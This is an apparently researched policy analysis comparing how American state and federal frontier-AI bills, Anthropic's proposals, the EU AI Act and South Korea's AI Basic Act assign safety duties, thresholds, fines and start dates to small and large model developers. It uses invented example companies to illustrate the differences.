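| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 and over $100 million in compute, or certain distilled models | More than $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Light |
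| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Light |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Light above $50 million in revenue, otherwise none |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending (large), or above $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) | Light |
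| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million or AI research and development above $1 billion | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 | None reported | Not applicable |

### Three invented developers

Consider three independent companies whose figures stay the same from year to year. All their revenue comes from AI, and all their spending counts as AI development.

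| | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending | Revenue over 36 months | Spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | $10 million | $1.5 billion | $30 million | $4.5 billion |
| B | 8 × 10^25 | $200 million | $400 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $800 million | $900 million | $2.4 billion |

Company A is a research laboratory with rich backers and hardly any customers. Company B sells a successful product built on a somewhat smaller model, and Company C is a growing challenger to the market leaders. The results below assume that 10^26 operations cost $100 million, an assumption that affects only the results for the original RAISE Act.

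| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Light duties | Exempt | Light duties |
| Original RAISE Act | Full duties | Exempt | Full duties |
| Great American AI Act | Exempt | Exempt | Light duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Light duties | Exempt | Large developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Full duties | Exempt | Exempt |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Full duties | Exempt | Full duties |
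| Ball's 2025 bill | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The biggest difference is between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, C needs a framework and a yearly audit, while A, which has trained a bigger model and spends almost twice as much, needs neither. Under Anthropic's framework, A has every duty and C has none. A is exempt from the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties because it has earned only $30 million in three years. If its revenue settled at $17 million a year instead of $10 million, it would eventually become a large developer without any change to its model. C is exempt from Anthropic's framework because it is $200 million below each of the two yearly thresholds.

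All three companies can afford to comply, so none needs relief on that ground. Complying with every duty is assumed to cost $2 million a year in total, which is about 0.1% of A's spending, 0.25% of C's and 0.5% of B's. It is also 20% of A's revenue, but investors fund A's spending, so low revenue is a poor reason to give it relief.

B is exempt under every test except Ball's. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, its model falls just short of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework covers models the size of B's but exempts B because its revenue and spending are too low. If B added 2.1 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, about a quarter more compute, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26. B would then have light duties in the three states, but under the FRONTIER Act it would immediately be a large developer, because it already meets both of the Act's financial tests.

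The compute threshold can also leave B out after its technology has improved. Better training methods might give B's next model the abilities of C's current one with no more than 8 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, and the Canary Institute wants that power reversed. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Anthropic recommends that a government agency review the threshold at least once a year, and suggests that testing a model's capabilities may eventually make more sense than measuring compute.

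### Anthropic's draft bill and the start-ups

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer.

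Safety advocates mostly attacked the draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Such checks would reduce the burden on a smaller developer but make its evaluation less useful.

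David Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint. On October 17 he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that larger companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily.

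A threshold of 10^25 operations is low for a law about the frontier. At early-2025 prices, a training run that large would cost around $10 million, which many venture-backed companies could raise, and more companies will be able to afford one as computing gets cheaper. But a low compute threshold does not by itself bring start-ups under the law. Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it also has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

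Suppose a start-up earns $5 million a year and trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations. If compute were the only test, the company would have every duty, and $2 million in compliance costs would take 40% of its revenue. Under the June size test, it would have none of these duties until its AI revenue grew a hundredfold or its yearly research spending reached $1 billion. Sacks's objection therefore depends on whether the draft keeps that test.

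It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic's draft bill has a size test. Baker Botts gives the revenue and spending figures only for the June framework, and the reports of Sacks's comments include neither figure. There are still good reasons to think the draft has one. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represents the proposals in the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the draft closely matches the framework, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Dropping the size test would also contradict Amodei's August defense of Anthropic's policy, which relied on exemptions for smaller companies.

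This evidence is indirect, and a draft can differ from the policy paper it is based on. Critics in Mowshowitz's collection said that the leaked text was weaker than the framework in several respects. Removing the size test would make the bill much broader, but they complained about weak enforcement and the displacement of state laws. The test has probably survived, and if so, Sacks is wrong about ordinary start-ups.

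A narrower version of his objection would also hold. If training with 10^25 operations becomes routine, the compute threshold will no longer separate frontier laboratories from ordinary software companies. The law would then cover almost any company with more than $500 million in AI revenue that trains its own models, even if those models were far behind the best ones. These would be established businesses, so the problem would be unnecessary regulation more than harm to start-ups. Raising the compute threshold or adopting the capability test that Anthropic has suggested would address it.

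Anthropic has promised changes to the draft, but has not announced any to its coverage. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, addressed criticism of how the draft displaces state laws, how it blocks models, how it defines catastrophic risk and whether it reflects the summer's incidents, in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He did not discuss the compute threshold or the size of the companies it would affect. Stating the revenue and spending limits beside the 10^25 threshold in the bill would answer most of Sacks's objection.

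## How does the European Union treat small providers of powerful models?

A small company that sells a very powerful model in the EU has the same safety duties as OpenAI or Google. The EU AI Act bases those duties on the model alone, regardless of the company's revenue, spending or staff. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Act makes compliance easier for small companies, but almost all of this relief concerns other kinds of AI regulation.

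The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. An American start-up that offers its model to European customers is therefore a provider.

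### The presumption of systemic risk

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing at the time.

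Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has booked enough chips for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations therefore cannot wait until training ends to notify it.

The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. Low revenue would be a weak argument because it isn't a characteristic of the model. Test results showing that the model is far less capable than the leading ones would be more relevant. The American state laws give a developer above 10^26 operations no comparable way to argue that its model is harmless.

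A provider whose model was designated by the Commission itself can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, so customers and researchers can see which models are subject to the heavier duties.

The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets its Under Secretary only raise one. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the Commission's change. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an adjustment. Better algorithms could justify a lower threshold because they make a model of a given size more capable, while more efficient hardware could justify a higher one because cheaper computing brings more ordinary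 companies above the existing threshold.

The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. If David Sacks is right that leading models now use about a hundred times as much compute, the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, so the Commission would then have legal grounds to raise it.

### The duties and the open-source exemption

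Some European duties apply to models trained with far less compute than frontier models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much compute cost roughly $100,000 at early-2025 prices. The compute threshold is only a guide. A weather model would probably fall outside the definition however much compute it used, because it performs a narrow task, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

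*Article 53* contains the basic duties for general-purpose models. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 55 adds safety duties for systemic-risk models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarizes these duties.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
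|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
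| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption depends on how a provider releases its model. The license must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Publishing weights for research use only does not qualify. Providers of any size can use the exemption, so a small open model from a technology giant qualifies on the same terms as one from a start-up.

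The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. This limit is sensible because nobody can recall published weights. If Heron, the invented start-up, gave away its frontier model in the EU under an open-source license, it would still have every duty in the last column.

The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion resembles New York's but is not limited to universities. The Act does not cover research or testing before a model reaches the market either.

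### Modifying someone else's model

Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about how it treats such companies.

If a model was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a start-up that fine-tunes it becomes a provider if it uses more than one-third of that amount, or 5 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost around $50 million at early-2025 prices. A start-up that used 2 × 10^25 operations would not become a provider, even though that is twice the systemic-risk threshold.

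A developer that becomes a new provider by modifying an existing model need only cover its own changes in its documentation, copyright policy and data summary. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider has all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A start-up often cannot find out how much compute the original model took, because many developers keep that figure secret. It must then use one-third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. In the example, a start-up that doesn't know the original figure reaches its limit with a fifteenth of the compute. Developers that publish their training compute therefore make compliance considerably easier for companies that build on their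 models.

The rule protects most small companies that adapt existing models, but compute is a rough measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks, because removing safeguards can take very little compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the one-third figure as indicative. The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). The Commission could therefore depart from the rule in an unusual case, but a start-up cannot be certain in advance when it would.

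### Relief by company size

Most of the Act's relief for small companies concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. A system is a finished product, while a model is a component that many products can share.

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and either at most €50 million in yearly turnover or at most €43 million in total assets, have had most of this relief from the start. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that also postponed the high-risk duties, extended much of it to "small mid-caps". These companies exceed the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. Lawmakers reasoned that mid-caps face similar administrative burdens to SMEs, and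 that a growing company should not suddenly face the rules for large ones. The Omnibus also let all SMEs simplify parts of their quality management, an option previously limited to microenterprises, the smallest class of SME.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps (since 2026) | Covers the duties for systemic-risk models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes | No |
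| Quality management in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simplified elements of quality management | Yes, if they have no partner or linked companies (before 2026, microenterprises only) | No | No |
| Lower fees for assessing a product before sale | Yes | No | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox | Yes, since 2026 | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines under Article 99 | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited uses of AI | No |

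A sandbox is a supervised program in which a company can develop and test a product for a limited time before selling it. If the Commission's AI Office sets one up at EU level, as the Omnibus allows, Heron could test a chatbot built on its own model there. Heron's duties for the model itself would stay the same, because the Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55.

These size definitions would work badly as a test for frontier safety duties. A company has to be below only one of the two financial limits, so a laboratory with 200 staff, €10 million in turnover and €2 billion of investors' money counts as an SME. The definitions add the figures of some major shareholders and linked companies to the company's own, but a laboratory with many separate investors could still qualify. The American spending tests are largely meant to cover such companies.

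### The fines

The lower maximum fines for small companies do not apply to providers of general-purpose models. Article 99, which covers most breaches of the Act, usually caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs the cap is whichever is lower, but only for fines "referred to in this Article", according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Fines on model providers come under Article 101, which sets a maximum of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, regardless of the provider's size.

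The difference is large for a company that sells both a model and a product. Suppose Heron, a company with €20 million in turnover, sells a chatbot built on its own model, and the AI Office supervises both.

| Heron gives the AI Office misleading information about | Rule for the maximum | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Its chatbot | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | €200,000 |
| Its model | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million |

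The maximum fine for the model is €15 million, which is 75 times as high and equals nine months of Heron's turnover. Every provider with turnover of €500 million or less faces the same maximum, because the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Heron would probably pay much less in practice. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was and keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them. Kaplow's point that lawsuits do little to deter companies that cannot pay is also an argument for a high maximum. A fine for breaking a safety rule can deter them before any harm occurs, but a maximum of €600,000, or 3% of Heron's turnover, would be far less than the assumed compliance cost of $2 million a year.

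### Proportionate compliance

Small model providers get some flexibility in how they comply. Recital 109 of the Act says that compliance should take account of a provider's size and allow simplified methods for SMEs, as long as copyright law is respected. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create exemptions, so a small provider still has to evaluate its model and reduce its risks.

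Small providers get their main practical help from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes ways to meet the duties. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the code; otherwise they must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The code is more useful to a start-up than to a large laboratory with its own safety team, because its drafters have already done part of the work of interpreting the law, which is the same whatever a provider's size.

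Article 56 of the AI Act requires reporting commitments under codes of practice to reflect differences in the participants' size and capacity. The safety chapter of the general-purpose AI code also lets SMEs and small mid-caps ask the AI Office for support with evaluations. Such support could be very useful to a company with no specialists in biological or cyber risks, though the code doesn't guarantee it.

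The Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies, but the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### The three invented developers in Europe

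If developers A, B and C all offer their largest models in the EU, the law presumes that all three models pose systemic risk.

| | Training compute | Multiple of the EU threshold | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 30 | Light duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| B | 8 × 10^25 | 8 | Exempt | All systemic-risk duties |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 20 | Large developer | All systemic-risk duties |

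The EU treats A more consistently than the American laws do. A has the largest model of the three, and its low revenue does not exempt it from any duty. B has the same safety duties in Europe as A, but it has the best chance of contesting the presumption because its model is the smallest and may be well behind the most advanced ones. However, the Act treats successful challenges as exceptional, and B would have to prove its case with evidence about the model.

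A could still avoid the European duties by keeping its model off the market and using it only for research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this option by treating some internal uses as placing a model on the market. These uses include processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that only experiments with its model falls outside these cases, but under the FRONTIER Act it would at least have to report critical safety incidents.

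### Industry and civil society

European business groups have complained more about the rules for high-risk systems than about those for the largest models. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, says that ACT's members found the high-risk duties disproportionate and that the Omnibus addresses several of their concerns. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a report which found that accumulating regulation raises compliance costs and makes markets harder to enter. That report called for special consideration for SMEs and mid-caps. These arguments are about EU regulation in general and do not show that the systemic-risk duties have kept any small company from training a model.

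PPC Land reported that Meta has refused to sign the code of practice. The refusal is evidence of opposition within the industry but only weak evidence about small providers, since Meta could easily afford to comply.

The Future Society, a civil society group, wanted stricter rules. Its highest estimate, made before the Act was final, put the cost of compliance at $134,000 for a start-up that spent $10 million on a model at the EU threshold. A company able to raise the $10 million can afford that.

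Sacks's objection to the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill applies more directly to the EU, which has no size test to exempt start-ups. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will cross the European threshold with models that are well behind the frontier. They will then have to comply in full, persuade the Commission that their model is an exception, or hope that the Commission raises the threshold.

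## When do the duties begin, and who may wait?

A start-up that crosses the EU's compute threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. One that outgrows California's revenue limit gets no extra time at all, while under the FRONTIER Act it would have at least 90 days to publish a safety framework. The start date of a duty can depend on four things:

- **The law's own timetable.** The duty begins on a calendar date, or a set time after enactment.
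- **The company's growth.** The duty begins when a company crosses a coverage threshold, or a set time afterwards. That extra time is an entry period.
- **An outside event.** The duty begins only after someone else acts, for example when an agency opens a reporting channel or licenses an inspector.
- **The end of a grace period on penalties.** The duty already binds, but fines for breaking it start later.

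A company can predict the first of these dates exactly and the second fairly well, but neither the company nor the public can predict an outside event.

### The dates in existing laws

| Law | Duty | Begins | Extra time for a company that grows into the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | All developer duties | January 1, 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | All developer duties | January 2027 | None reported |
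| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection, truthful statements | January 1, 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration and summaries of internal risk (large developers) | January 1, 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework (large developers) | January 1, 2028 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit (large developers) | January 1, 2028 | 90 days |
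| EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | None, apart from two weeks to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model |
| EU AI Act | Duties for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Not applicable |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety duties for the most powerful models | January 22, 2026; fines no earlier than January 2027 | None reported |

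New York's legislature pushed back the RAISE Act's start date when it amended the Act. The duties and the fines seem to start together, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to prepare before the Act enters into force. But the article also calls the change a delay in enforcement, which could mean that the duties already apply and only the fines are delayed. The new office that will oversee the Act can add reporting requirements by regulation, and these could have later start dates.

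The public gets information about incidents later than regulators do. California's emergency services office will begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries by January 1, 2027, a year after companies had to start reporting, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

### Two dates in Illinois

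Published summaries disagree about when incident reporting begins in Illinois. A table in the National Law Review gives January 1, 2028, for incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protection. If that date were right, no frontier developer, large or small, would have to report a critical safety incident to Illinois during 2027.

The statute does not support the later date. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its provisions on incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblowers contain no other start date. The drafters wrote "Beginning January 1, 2028" into the framework duty and a similar phrase into the audit duty, so they knew how to postpone a duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) likewise attaches the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit.

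A company that relied on the table could therefore fail to report incidents for a year. A large developer that did so would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, a small frontier developer would also break the law but would not face that penalty.

The split between 2027 and 2028 leaves some duties with little content in the first year. When a large developer releases a model in 2027, its transparency report must summarize any risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so one that has made no assessment can argue that it has nothing to send.

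Most large developers will have a framework anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following those of California and New York, which use the same size test and will both require a framework by January 2027. California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in the state, as Morrison Foerster points out, so it may reach a developer whose offices are all in Chicago. The main relief in Illinois is the extra year before the audit, since neither of the other states requires an audit at all.

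### When a company crosses a revenue threshold

California classifies frontier developers as large based on their revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 therefore becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, and must have a framework that day.

SB 53 has no entry period, but growing companies get some time to prepare because the test uses the previous year's revenue. Suppose a developer earns $75 million every month in 2027. Its revenue passes $500 million in late July, which leaves it about five months to prepare. A company that passes the limit on December 20 has less than two weeks. If its accountants don't finish the year's figures until February, it may not know for certain that it counts as large until after its framework is due.

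The test can also give a fast-growing company a long unofficial deferral. A laboratory that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 counts as small throughout 2027, so it has only light duties during the year when it gains most of its customers.

Illinois uses the same test but gives a company 90 days to hire an auditor. The company that becomes large on January 1, 2028, must have a framework that day and an auditor by March 31. This order makes sense because the auditor needs a framework to check. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted version, so the public could wait until well after March for the results.

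A company can also become a large frontier developer by starting to train its first frontier model. For example, if a software company that has earned billions for years begins its first such training run on June 1, 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer that day. California and Illinois law both require it to have a framework at once, and Illinois law also requires it to have an auditor by August 30.

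An entry period is less risky for the software company than for a company that crosses the revenue threshold by growing its sales. The software company's model does not yet exist, and if training takes four months, the auditor will be in place before it is finished. The company with growing sales may already have a frontier model that millions of people use.

### Duties before fines in Europe and South Korea

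Under the EU AI Act, the grace period on fines for model providers ran from August 2, 2025, to August 2, 2026. It gave the Commission time to build up its AI Office before it had to enforce anything.

Under Article 111 of the Act, a provider of any size that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025, has until August 2, 2027, to bring it into compliance. Models released on or after August 2, 2025, get no extra time. The deferral helps companies that already had models on the market, mostly established ones, but not a start-up that releases its first model in 2026.

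There is a practical reason to give providers more time for older models. A provider must publish a summary of its training data, and it may not have kept good records for a model trained before the law existed. This reason is weaker for the safety duties, because a provider can test an old model for dangerous capabilities as easily as a new one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and its safety duties have the same compute threshold as the American state laws, 10^26 operations. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Fines are at most 30 million won, or around $20,000, so the grace period saves a frontier developer very little money. It mainly signals that officials would rather advise companies than punish them while the rules are new.

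No American frontier law uses a grace period of this kind. It would suit a company that has just become large, since the company would have to publish a framework on time but would not be fined for honest mistakes in it. The public would get the information sooner than under a deferral. But a company willing to break the law could ignore the duty until the fines began.

### The FRONTIER Act, duty by duty

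The FRONTIER Act gives different duties different start dates. The table shows when each duty would begin if the new Congress passed the July text again and it became law on March 1, 2027. It gives dates for companies already covered by then and for a small frontier developer that first qualifies as large on March 1, 2028.

| Duty | What the start date depends on | Already covered at enactment | First large on March 1, 2028 |
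|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, with no false statements | Enactment | March 1, 2027 | Already binding |
| 24-hour warning of imminent danger | Enactment | March 1, 2027 | Already binding |
| 72-hour incident report | Opening of a reporting channel, due within 180 days | By August 28, 2027, if the channel is on time | Already binding |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use (large) | Opening of a second channel, due within 180 days | After the channel opens | First summary within three months |
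| Framework, auditor and registration (large) | One year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later | March 1, 2028 | May 30, 2028 |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier (very large) | One year after the first suitable license or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later | No fixed date | Not applicable |

The second company's framework deadline is May 30, 2028, the later of one year after enactment (March 1) and 90 days after the company qualifies (May 30). If Congress had passed the bill on September 1, 2027, the company would have until September 1, 2028. The 90-day period therefore affects only companies that become large more than about nine months after enactment. Companies that qualify earlier all have the one-year deadline.

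The bill measures a developer's size on the first day of each month, which can add a little more time. A developer whose 36-month spending passes $1 billion on March 2 does not count as large until April 1, and its framework is due on June 30, almost four months after it crossed the threshold.

The entry period also seems to be available only once, because it runs from the day a developer "first qualifies" as large. A company that shrinks out of the tier and returns two years later would owe all the duties immediately. This is reasonable, because the company should still have its old framework. It also removes one reason to move back and forth across the threshold.

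A developer that publishes its framework late could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day delay could therefore cost up to $30 million, which is more than a year's revenue for the smallest developers classed as "large". Late registration carries a separate penalty of $10,000 a day, or $300,000 for the same delay.

Duties with no stated start date, including transparency reports on new and substantially modified models, would apply from the day the bill became law. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary 180 days to define which modifications count as substantial. Until then, a developer that adds a feature to its model would have to interpret the bill's general definition itself and could be penalized for getting it wrong. A short delay would be easier to justify for reports on modifications than for reports on new models.

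The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce immediate power to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not its developer is large. A developer waiting for its framework deadline would still be subject to these emergency orders. But the government can act only on dangers it knows about, and for up to six months there might be no federal channel for routine incident reports.

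### Duties that wait for the government

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to send its 72-hour incident reports "through the mechanism" that the Under Secretary sets up. If that mechanism isn't ready after 180 days, a developer cannot comply exactly as the bill describes. It is also unclear whether a developer that discovers a theft of weights before then would have to report it once the mechanism is ready.

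Illinois avoids this problem with simpler wording. Its emergency management agency must also set up a reporting channel, but developers must report to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. A company could email its report if the official form did not exist yet. Congress could adopt the same wording at no cost to developers.

However, the Illinois duty covers fewer incidents than the FRONTIER Act's. Illinois counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act requires only the theft itself.

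The bill's longest open-ended wait applies to the largest companies. A very large developer's duty to hire a licensed verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement" or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later.

The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days but has no deadline for granting a license. The duty would begin one year after the first suitable verifier received a license, so a license granted on January 1, 2028, would make the duty begin on January 1, 2029. If no organization ever qualified, the duty would never begin, even though the bill does not explicitly exempt these companies.

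Delay is quite possible because the standard for a license is demanding. The Under Secretary must find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to keep the risk from the models it assesses acceptable. The applicant also needs people who understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the companies it would assess. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which should make the work more attractive.

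Under the bill, a single licensed verifier with room for only one client would start the countdown for every very large developer. If nobody else had obtained a license a year later, all but one of the roughly five companies in that tier would owe a duty they could not carry out. The bill provides no extension for a company that can't find a verifier.

The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers there are, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out of the market. Congress would learn from these reports if the system had stalled, but the reports would not start the duty. A fixed final date would solve more of the problem. For example, the duty could begin no later than three years after enactment, and government staff could do the assessment for any company that showed no licensed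 verifier was available.

### A possible gap in state law

The bill's section on state law would take effect on enactment, which could leave a period with fewer enforceable duties than there are now. States could no longer enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In the example above, if that phrase covers existing state laws, the framework duties in California, New York and Illinois would become unenforceable on March 1, 2027, a year before the federal framework is due.

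The gap for 72-hour incident reports would last until the federal channel opened, which could take six months or longer. The bill's text leaves the meaning of "new" unclear, but a court could read it as covering only obligations that states create after the bill passes. SB 53 and the other laws already enacted would then stay in force, which may prevent the gap.

Trahan's planned rewrite should make the gap less likely. Under the version she summarized in November, states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast. The final wording still matters because a court comparing the two laws as a whole might find them equivalent, even though a state framework duty that applies today is clearly more protective than a federal one that starts next year. Congress could avoid this dispute by displacing each state duty only when the matching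 federal duty begins.

### No waiting period for small developers as such

None of the frontier laws or published federal bills discussed here appears to contain a deferral specifically for small developers, so there are no lengths, conditions or exceptions to compare. A less prominent bill could contain one, and Trahan's new text might add one. Instead, there are deferrals for everyone, such as the extra year before Illinois's audits, and entry periods for companies that have just become large.

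The absence makes sense, because small frontier developers are already exempt from the expensive duties, and postponing their light ones would save them little.

A company that has just outgrown the exemption has a better claim to more time, and the FRONTIER Act's 90 days partly serve as a deferral for such companies. But the Act does not limit the 90 days to companies that were recently small. A large technology company that had already spent $20 billion on AI would get the same 90 days if it began training its first frontier model.

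The deferral also covers only some duties. A newly large developer can go 90 days without a framework, but it must still report incidents, as it did before. It may release a new model on the 89th day with a transparency report that, like a small developer's, contains no assessment of catastrophic risk. A stricter bill could require the framework within 90 days or before the company's next release, whichever came first.

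### The reasons for waiting

Supporters of delay usually give practical reasons. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the 2028 date gives developers time to build compliance programs and coordinate them with their California and New York programs. Morrison Foerster similarly points to the extra time companies have in New York to work out which duties apply to them. Both analyses come from law firms that advise developers, so they explain how a company can use the time and don't discuss whether the public should grant it.

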